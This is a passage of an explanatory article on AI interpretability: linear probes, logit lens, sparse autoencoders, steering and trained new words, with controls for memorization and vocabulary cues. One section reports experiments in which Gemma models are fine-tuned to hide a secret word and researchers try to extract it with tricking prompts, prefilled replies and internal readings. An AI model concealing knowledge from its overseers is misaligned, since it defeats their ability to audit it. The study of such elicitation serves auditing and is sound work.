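comes out close to 1 for the datura texts and close to 0 for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. Finally, the tester tries the probe on new texts. The tester has to know which texts are about the concept, but the concept doesn't need a name in the model's vocabulary.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It turns the activity at an earlier layer into token predictions, so it can show a concept only through a token. If the model splits "datura" into pieces, the lens will show a fragment at best. The right meaning may also appear as a word in another language, as Bafna and colleagues found.

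A sparse autoencoder breaks h down into parts. Researchers train it for a particular model and layer, using activity from a large amount of text. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and approximates each h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum match h closely while keeping nearly all the a's at zero. The features don't come with names, so researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most, finding the tokens closest to its direction, or having a language model describe it. A text about datura might activate features for plants, poison and flowers, with none for datura itself. The model could still have a concept of datura, because the dictionary may not contain a feature for it.

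| Tool | What the tester needs in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labeled texts for the concept | Anything the tester didn't think to label |
| Logit lens | A vocabulary token that stands for the concept | Concepts whose names take several tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained dictionary for that model and layer | Concepts without a feature of their own |

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

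Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to measure how much more a model knows than it expresses. For each question, they take a set of correct and incorrect answers, give every answer a score, and compare each correct answer with each incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The formula works with any kind of score, so it allows a fair comparison between what a model expresses and what a probe can read from its internal activity.

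The researchers used three scores that don't require access to the model's internal activity: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a probe that read the model's activity after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer.

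One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
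| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 1. K depends only on the order of the answers. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so a tester who checked only whether each answer passed 0.5 would have missed that the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer.

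The full experiment tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model judge them. If the true answer had not come up, they added it by hand. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, pairing its correct answer to each with a wrong one. They removed overlaps with the test questions so that the probe could not learn the tested facts during training.

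On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores (0.70 instead of 0.50, for example). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging whether an answer was correct when asked directly.

For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model had given the right answer in other words lowered the figure to 7.2 percent. The model got all 1,000 answers wrong on 56 percent of the questions, so the probe detected full knowledge in only about one in eight of those cases.

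These cases resemble Qwen2.5-72B picking "unilateralism" out of a list. The model had already read the true answer when the probe examined its activity, so the result shows that it could distinguish the answer from wrong ones, not that the answer was present beforehand. Luck may also have contributed, since a random ranking puts the right answer first one time in 11 if there are ten different wrong answers, but only one time in 101 if there are a hundred.

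A less likely explanation is that the probe learned to favor answers the model would probably write. It could have learned this because the correct answers in its training data were the model's top choices and the wrong ones were drawn at random. But such a probe would have ranked the never-written answers near the bottom.

The gap also makes the models' answers less accurate in practice. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7 percent, and it would have been 32.0 percent if the true answer had always been among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question and tested no model above 9 billion parameters because the method is resource-intensive. They also warn that a single error by the judge can change whether a model appears to have full knowledge of a fact.

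### A word that the model must not write

In most experiments, nobody knows for certain what a model represents, so a tester can't tell whether a reading method has missed something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this problem by building models with a known secret. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one common noun, such as "smile", but never writes it. The noun did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

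The researchers collected ten responses from each model and read the activity at layer 32 of 42. With the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability over the response, dropped the tokens the model had written, and kept those with the highest averages. With a ready-made sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features, they took the features most active on average and matched them to words. For comparison, they tried several methods that use only the model's text.

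| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten tries | Correct tries |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
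| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

Another model guessed 19 of the 20 words from the hints, so the models giving the hints had clearly learned the words. But the logit lens ranked the right word first in at least one response for only seven models. A model may therefore have a concept even when a tester finds no trace of it with these tools.

Looking at the top five candidates found more words, but at least four of the five were wrong each time. That is acceptable for someone who is trying to find an unknown secret and can check a short list. A tester who already has a word in mind needs to know how often unrelated words also reach the top five.

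These success rates are probably too high for ordinary models. The researchers picked layer 32 because they had seen the secret words appear there, and every secret was a single token, which suits the logit lens. The training may also have made the secrets easier to read. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) explain that models fine-tuned only on a narrow task can carry traces of it in their internal activity whatever they are doing. An earlier draft of the follow-up had this flaw, which made the reading methods "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo models. For the final version, they mixed ten times as many unrelated conversations into the training data.

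The follow-up also scored the features of the sparse autoencoder in a way that favors informative ones:

score = (average activity in the text) × log(1 / share of all text in which the feature is active)

A feature that is active in half of all text gets a multiplier of about 0.7, and one that is active in one token in 10,000 gets about 9.2. Without this adjustment, features for punctuation or common grammar can crowd out the concept.

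A small auditing model then tried to guess the secret from one response plus the output of a reading tool. The tools generally helped when the Taboo models were giving hints. They did not help when applied to the original Gemma, which had no secret, so the information must have come from the fine-tuned models. Every method largely failed when the Taboo models were asked for the word directly. A model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may be absent from its activity at that point. A tester looking for datura should record the activity while the model is working on a question about the plant, not while it is saying it doesn't know the name.

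### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labels, so it may succeed by memorizing them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels parts of speech. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, the probe can learn to output "verb" whenever it detects "walk", without detecting the word's role in the sentence.

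Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from such memorization. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 model that turned words in context into lists of numbers. Their control task assigned every word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Since the labels had nothing to do with language, a probe could predict them only by memorizing which label went with which word. They defined

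selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could learn nearly any labeling, so its success on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it from 1,000 internal units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

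Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer just because it made individual words easier to identify.

Later researchers questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task can be rather trivial, since a lookup table of the training words would solve most of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the task fell substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the model's activity as well as the probe's capacity to memorize. The measure is still used, however. According to the review *Understanding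 AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means one can't tell whether the probe has used irrelevant clues.

A control task checks only a probe's successes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that deciding when a probe's failure is informative is a separate problem. One safeguard is to build the same kind of probe, with the same number of texts, for a concept the model certainly knows. If a probe for roses also fails, the failure of a probe for datura is not evidence that the model doesn't know what datura is.

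Another way to rule out memorization is to test the probe on concepts that were not in its training data. A probe that has seen labels for datura may have learned about datura from the labels. If a probe trained only on statements about other plants can also separate true from false statements about datura, the knowledge about datura must have come from the model, unless the wording of the statements revealed which were true.

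### Could it be responding to vocabulary?

Texts about datura contain words such as "trumpet", "toxic" and "seeds". A probe that separates these texts from texts about roses may only be detecting those words. To check, a tester can train a second classifier on the same texts using word counts alone. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

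Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, made this comparison for 201 mathematical concepts. A language model wrote up to 90 texts about each concept and had instructions not to name it, although 38 percent of the texts did so anyway. For each concept c, Gangloff computed a concept vector, which is the average activity for its texts minus the average over all concepts:

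v = (average h for texts about c) − (average h over all concepts)

The closer the model's activity on a text lies to this direction, the more the text should be about the concept. In four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, these directions ranked a text about the right concept above another text 72 to 79 percent of the time. A version built from word counts did so 98 percent of the time. Avoiding a concept's name was not enough, because the other words in the text still revealed the subject.

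Gangloff then tried a question that word counts could not easily settle. The integers form an abelian group, meaning that the order of addition doesn't matter (2 + 3 equals 3 + 2). The rearrangements of three objects also form a group, but not an abelian one, because swapping one pair and then another can give a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Gangloff trained a linear probe to separate true statements, such as "the integers are an abelian group", from similar false ones, such as the same claim about the rearrangements. For each kind of structure tested, the probe was trained only on statements about other structures.

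The probe's AUC was about 0.85 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 32 billion (0.5 is guessing). The same kind of probe trained on word counts scored only 0.20 on structures missing from its training data and 0.58 on statements about new objects. Separating a true statement from a near miss is much stronger evidence of conceptual knowledge than sorting texts by subject, because both statements use the vocabulary of group theory.

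The concept vectors failed this second test. When they were used to classify which objects belonged to a structure, their AUC was between 0.44 and 0.67. But when Gangloff built similar vectors from questions such as "Is x a c?" and read the activity at the object's name, the AUC on such questions rose to between 0.82 and 0.89. The models had represented which objects belonged to a structure, but the first method averaged the wrong texts and read the activity at the wrong place.

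### Texts without the telltale words

Researchers can also remove the words a probe might rely on. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and transferred them to one with 3 billion. They compared the AUCs of the probes and word-count classifiers on three versions of each test: the standard version, one that excluded every text containing any of the 50 most indicative words, and one in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary.

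| Concept | Method | Standard test | Without telling words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Positive or negative opinion | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | Word counts | 0.982 | no examples left | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | no examples left | 0.778 |

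For toxic language, the probe stayed accurate without the telling words, so it must have used something other than those words. It still lost accuracy when the vocabulary was similar. For attempts to bypass safety rules, every positive example contained at least one telling word, and word counts did better than the probe in both remaining tests. Those examples can't show whether the probe detects the concept.

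*Structured but Silent* (2026) used misleading words instead of removing the helpful ones. Its probes used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, they got all three parts of the classification right 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for predictions based on word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60.5 percent for the probes and 38.6 percent for word counts. The probes were still much more accurate, but their drop of more than 30 points suggests that they had partly relied on wording, unless the misleading requests were also harder in other ways.

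*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) supports this mixed picture. It traced probes back to features of the model's activity and found that some features were specific to a subject, such as the names of cities, while others responded to keywords in titles or to common English function words.

Emotions allow a stricter test because a story can convey grief without naming it. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey eight emotions without using any emotion words. In one, a table is set for two, but one plate is untouched and a small urn stands across from it. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so that grief, for example, doesn't always involve a death. Keeman tested six Llama and Gemma models on these scenes, along with 96 neutral scenes and 80 ordinary texts that contain emotion words.

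Probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones almost perfectly. They classified none of 24 detailed but neutral stories as emotional, so they were not just detecting vivid writing. Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder without the keywords. The largest drop in AUC was from 0.999 to 0.933, in a model with about a billion parameters. In the models with 8 or 9 billion, the drop was less than 0.02.

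Keeman also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Probes trained on texts with keywords scored 0.81 to 0.94 on texts without them. Probes trained on texts without keywords transferred better, scoring 0.92 to 0.96 on texts with them. Yet in four of the six models, the models' internal activity clustered more by whether the texts contained keywords than by emotion.

The words in the scenes may still hint at the emotion. Keeman checked them against lists of emotion words, but "urn" suggests grief without being on such a list. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a larger check on texts of this kind, used two word lists and a language-model classifier. It also ran all three on texts full of emotion words to confirm that they could detect emotion. The word lists did not rate the keyword-free texts as more emotional than neutral ones, but the classifier did. Neither check replaces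 a word-count classifier trained on the scenes themselves, which could learn that "urn" goes with grief. Keeman's use of several situations for each emotion makes it harder to identify the emotion from such words but doesn't rule it out.

### Using a probe when the name is missing

A tester can combine these controls with substitute words. Suppose a model can't produce "datura" from a description. The tester could train a probe on texts that call the plant "jimsonweed" or only describe it, then test it on texts that say "thorn apple". If the probe responds to these but not to texts about apples with thorns, the model probably connects the names. The comparison texts should be about other poisonous plants, such as hemlock, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting words like "toxic". A word-count classifier should also fail on the same texts.

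Even then, the probe may only be combining details in the text, such as a white flower and a spiny seed case. A harder test would be to train a probe for "poisonous" on other plants and apply it to a description of datura that mentions only its appearance. A high score would be evidence that the model had added a fact missing from the text, provided that the probe gave low scores to descriptions of similar-looking harmless plants.

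## Activating a concept directly or giving it a new name

A probe can show that a model's internal activity contains information about datura, but the model may never use that information. To find out whether it can, a tester has to change something in the model or its input and see whether the output changes. The tester can do this without the usual word, either by pushing the internal activity toward the concept, which is called steering, or by training a new word for the concept and putting it in an ordinary prompt.

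In its simplest form, steering adds a direction v to the activity h at one layer:

h′ = h + a · v

The number a sets how strongly the direction is added. If an image generator draws the wrong plant for "thorn apple" but draws datura once a tester adds the direction for datura, its later layers must be able to turn that activity into the right picture. A strong enough push in any direction will change the picture, so the tester should check that random directions of the same strength do not produce datura.

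### A picture that ordinary instructions did not produce

Park and colleagues' experiment with colored circles is an unusually clear test of this kind because the researchers knew exactly what each model was trained on: 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked the model for small blue circles, using numbers for size and color instead of sentences. A weak blue, for example, was 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue. A separate program checked whether the circle in each generated picture had the right size and color.

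Early in training, the model responded to the instruction for a small blue circle with something close to one of the three familiar combinations. In some of the five training runs, it produced the right picture nearly every time after about 8,000 steps, but in the others it kept failing.

The researchers then tried two other ways of asking. One changed the conditioning vector h, the model's internal version of the instruction, by adding blueness and removing largeness:

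h′ = h + α · h_blue − β · h_large

The other method exaggerated the color in the instruction, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), without changing the model's internals. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward.

Neither method worked much before that point, so neither can have supplied the ability by itself. The timing is also telling, because two very different methods began to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues infer that the model could already draw the circle by then, and that it spent the later steps learning to connect the instruction with what it could draw. To check, they took the component that processes instructions from the fully trained model and put it into earlier versions. Ordinary instructions then worked from about 6,000 steps in some runs but not in others, so the explanation may not hold for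 every model.

The comparison somewhat favors the interventions. The researchers tried five strengths of blue, including the ordinary instruction, and reported the best result. The score reported for exaggerated colors therefore could not be lower than the ordinary instruction's. The researchers also tried four values each for α and β. But extra attempts can't explain why all of them failed earlier in training.

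In a variation of the experiment that is closer to the problem of missing words, the models learned to draw red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but the researchers hid the word "red" in some descriptions of red triangles. As they hid it more often, the models came to treat redness as part of being a triangle. When asked for a blue triangle, they drew a purple one and eventually a red one. When half of the red-triangle descriptions lacked the color, ordinary instructions still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerating the blue worked after about 1,000. Captions on the web may have a similar effect, since people rarely mention that a strawberry is red. Park and colleagues show a large image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a "yellow strawberry".

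They also trained a model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, leaving out women wearing hats. After two million steps, instructing the model to produce a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without one. But changing the model's internal activity began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps. An ability can therefore stay hidden throughout training, and a tester who used only ordinary instructions would have concluded that the model lacked it.

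These results show that such hidden abilities can exist, but not how many of a large model's failures they explain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations, which their pictures did not contain. The models also followed the instructions for "small" and "blue" separately and failed only to combine them. A generator that misreads "thorn apple" has a different problem, because it associates the name with the wrong thing.

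### How researchers train a new word

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's first layer. To train a new word, researchers add a token with its own embedding e and collect examples of what the model should produce when the token is in the prompt. They then adjust e to make those examples more probable, while every other number in the model stays fixed:

choose e to minimize the average of −log P(example | prompt containing e)

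In BERT, for instance, an embedding has 768 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. The model behaves as before whenever the new word is absent. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) got better results from new words than from a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings.

*Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023) used this method to replace poor category names in CLIP, the 2021 image-recognition model. Some original names were ambiguous, such as "bow", and others were too technical. The researchers trained one new word per category on 16 pictures. Across 11 tests, average accuracy on those categories rose from 69.4 to 82.8 percent. Accuracy on categories that kept their ordinary names stayed at 74.2 percent.

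Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers, in Google's small model Gemma-3-4B. Each word had 2,100 training examples, in which a question ended with a request for that kind of answer. On 100 new questions, they measured how far the word moved the model from its ordinary behavior toward the examples:

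gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of that gap, shortening answers to about two sentences. The average over the seven words was 92 percent, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

### Synonyms that only a machine would accept

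Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma for synonyms of its new words. One synonym it gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences on average, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The word also worked in a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and a lack answer, Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that explicitly requesting a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone.

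The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they have a similar effect on the model, though people would not consider them synonyms. A thesaurus would not suggest them, so a tester's list of substitute words may leave out some that work. A word that produces the right behavior also may not name the concept in any ordinary sense.

A model's list of synonyms for a new word is also an unreliable guide to what the word came to mean in training. Hewitt and colleagues started three of the new words with a copy of the embedding of "accurate" and the other four with a copy of the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For a word that was supposed to make it use "like" very often, it gave "solitary", "lone" and "single", and none of these closed more than 5 percent of the gap. The lists seem to reflect the starting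 words at least as much as the training.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports the same problem with soft prompts, which are strings of trained embeddings that need not match any word. In six models, 84 to 100 percent of the embeddings were still closest to their starting token after training, even though in five of the models they had moved far from it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) starts its soft prompts from the embedding of a single space, which adds no meaning. Starting from meaningful words gave less reliable results.

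One of the new words stood for something that has no usual name. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that a stronger Gemini model considered more probable than a reference answer. With the new word, 66.7 percent of Gemma's answers met that standard, compared with 28.1 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. But a new word for short answers did better, at 72.2 percent, and most of the answers produced with the first word were also short, so Gemma may have learned little more than to answer briefly.

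The researchers argue against this explanation by citing requests for answers that were both probable and full of numbers. Only 3.9 percent of those answers were short, but 24.4 percent met the probability standard, compared with 10.2 percent when the request mentioned only numbers. The new word evidently conveyed something besides length, though much less than its overall score suggests.

### Naming shapes to compare them

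Names can also help a model with a task that doesn't seem to need them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a shape in one picture and asked which of four shapes in another picture matched it. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

The smallest model, Qwen3VL-2B, matched 29.0 percent of the squiggles correctly when it had to answer at once. When the researchers instead compared the model's internal activity for the shapes at the best layer and picked the closest match, they got 74.2 percent right. The model had much of the information it needed but did not use it. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy on familiar shapes from 54.1 to 97.3 percent but did not help with the squiggles.

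The researchers then taught the model an arbitrary name for each squiggle. The training pictures showed one or two shapes at a time, so the model never practiced comparing shapes between pictures. The table shows its accuracy on the matching task afterwards, along with Gemma3-4B's.

| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
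| People's names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of objects, such as "anchor" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, they now called both the reference shape and choice D a "brick" and concluded that D was the answer, instead of describing the shapes as before.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than adding a new word to a frozen model, because Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned the models. The training may have improved the models' perception of the squiggles as well as teaching them names. After training with object names, Qwen3VL-2B exceeded the 74.2 percent that the researchers had obtained from its internal activity before training. The choice of names mattered, since the three sets of names gave quite different results. But the names also differed in length, from one token for the objects to nearly five for the random strings, and the best set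 for one model was not the best for the other.

Names were also unnecessary. When the researchers trained the models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of pictures without names, both models matched 98.7 percent of new squiggles of the same complexity. They also did well on mazes, which were not in the training pictures. A model that fails to compare two unfamiliar flowers may therefore need either a name for them or practice in comparing.

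### Revealing a concept or teaching it

A new word gets its meaning from examples, and those examples may teach the model the concept instead of revealing that the model already had it. In textual inversion, a technique Parisot and colleagues built on, researchers train a word on a few pictures of one specific object, and an image generator can then draw that object in new settings. Photographs of datura could likewise teach a generator what the plant looks like, even if it had never learned this before. Parisot and colleagues' gain in accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason, because the 16 pictures per category may have supplied the missing knowledge.

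Embeddings are limited in what they can teach a model. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explains that training a prompt works only if the new task is not too different from those in the model's original training, because the fixed part of the model has to perform the task. An embedding could still teach a new flower to a generator that can already draw petals, leaves and trumpet shapes.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much information a trained prompt can supply. They asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Dante was born in", then replaced the words around the name with embeddings. They trained these separately for each type of fact, using up to 1,000 facts about other people or things. Accuracy rose from 31.1 percent with prompts written by people to 48.6 percent with the trained ones.

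Trained prompts still produced some correct answers when the researchers gave BERT random weights, so that it knew nothing. Most of these answers came from prompts that made the model repeat the most common answer in the training facts. The earlier correct answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed of knowledge that the ordinary wording had failed to bring out, even though knowing where Dante was born should not help with anyone else's birthplace.

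Names also contained clues. A simple program that only counted which words went with which answers got 24.6 percent right overall and 62.0 percent on manufacturers, because a name like "BMW M Coupe" contains the answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore called a fact "easy" if either this program or a version of BERT that started from random weights or random embeddings could predict it after training on the other facts, and "hard" otherwise.

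| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Trained | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The gain was 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the trained prompts revealed, but it may still be too high, because the researchers could not rule out subtler patterns in the training facts. Trained prompts also introduced errors. With one, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, the most common answer in the data about continents.

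A tester can apply the same control to a new word by training the word in a copy of the model with random weights. If the word works there too, its success in the real model is not evidence of earlier knowledge. Failure there is less conclusive because prompts are harder to train in a random model, so Zhong and colleagues also tried randomizing only BERT's embeddings.

Another control is an untrained embedding. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) found that adding random embeddings to the prompts of reasoning problems improved results about as much as adding trained ones. The random embeddings contained no learned information, so the benefit came from disturbing the model's first choices, which led it to try more varied solutions. If a random embedding helps a model describe datura as much as the trained word does, the training does not explain the improvement.

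Hewitt and colleagues use a different check, which they call plug-in evaluation. They had Gemma answer 12 questions about each new word, had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the answers into a written instruction, and gave Gemma that instruction in place of the new word. The instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average. Because the instructions were in ordinary words, Gemma must have been able to give such answers before the training. *Your Model Already Knows* uses a similar test. Since any new instruction might help, it also includes for comparison an instruction that the model writes without seeing the trained embeddings.

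This check works better for styles of answering than for plants, because an instruction to draw a white, trumpet-shaped flower would supply the knowledge being tested. Failing the check is also inconclusive. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, a soft prompt for mathematics worked mainly by making a model verify its intermediate results, yet written instructions to verify its work closed at most 2.1 percent of the gap.

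The amount of training a new word needs may also indicate whether the model already knew the concept. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, but that a hidden one may need very little data to bring out. A tester could train one word for datura and another for an invented plant of similar complexity. If the word for datura needs far fewer pictures, the model probably already knew something about datura.

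The best evidence would be the model showing knowledge that the examples did not contain. As with a probe, a tester could train the new word on descriptions of datura's appearance and then ask the model whether the plant is safe to eat. A second new word, for a harmless plant that looks similar, would serve as a control.

### Choosing what to steer with

Steering needs no training of this kind, but it does need a direction, and the obvious choice is the one that a probe has found. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that this can be a poor choice. The direction that best detects a concept takes account of how much the activity varies for other reasons, while the plain difference between the averages does not:

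mean difference: d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

best detector: w = Σ⁻¹d

Σ describes how much the activity varies among texts of the same kind. Suppose that texts about datura raise one number in h by 2 and another by 1, and that among texts on the same subject the first has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. If the two vary independently, the detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. Steering along w would therefore mostly change the second number, although the concept changes the first one more.

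Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two for truthfulness and positive sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength until each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering toward truthfulness with the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

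For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered better than either. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. In 59 of 60 cases across different layers, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. So if steering with a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still be able to use the concept.

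Steering can also appear to work better in some models than in others just because of how researchers measure it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. When they used a common method, with the same strength setting and relative layer in every model, the effect seemed to grow steadily with size in the Qwen3 models.

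But the same setting was a bigger push in some models than in others, amounting to between 12 and 27 percent of the size of their ordinary activity. Wu and colleagues corrected this by setting the strength as a fraction c of that size, written ‖h‖:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v, where v has length one

They also chose the layer and strength for each model using some of the concepts and measured the effect on others. Steering then worked at every model size. Among Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the effect showed no significant trend with size, although the data did not rule out a moderate increase. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then shrank as stronger steering damaged the model's output. A tester who tries a single setting can therefore miss a real effect.

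Wu and colleagues counted a concept as steerable only if it passed three checks. Adding the direction for Paris had to make "Paris" more probable relative to "Tokyo", adding the direction for Tokyo had to do the reverse, and adding random directions had to have neither effect. A test of datura could again use hemlock as the comparison.

A direction that passes these checks may still only make the model more likely to produce a particular word. But in one of Wu and colleagues' examples, steering toward Paris led a story to the Eiffel Tower, so the direction affected more than the city's name. A tester could try the same with datura by steering the model while it writes about a garden. If the model describes trumpet-shaped flowers and warns about poison without naming the plant, it can use the concept even if it cannot produce the word.

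## How many words, prompts and samples justify a verdict

A model can pass or fail any of these tests by chance, so a tester has to decide how much success or failure justifies a verdict. Under a lenient standard, a model has stored something if it can reliably produce it in at least one setting, while under a strict standard, it knows something only if it succeeds however the tester words the question.

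Researchers were already using both standards in 2020. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on 100,000 facts and then changed the queries slightly. The model answered 98 percent of the original queries correctly, and 95 percent after the researchers added an ellipsis. The paper contrasts this check with searching for the wording that works best for each fact.

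### One success or success every time

Calderon and colleagues turned the two standards into definitions and applied both to the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact. One example is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the band Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions recreate the context in which a model probably encountered the fact. The model reads the start of the Wikipedia article, which stops just before Paterson's name, and either continues the text or answers a question about it. Four questions leave out the article. Two of these ask for the bassist in different words, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

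Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

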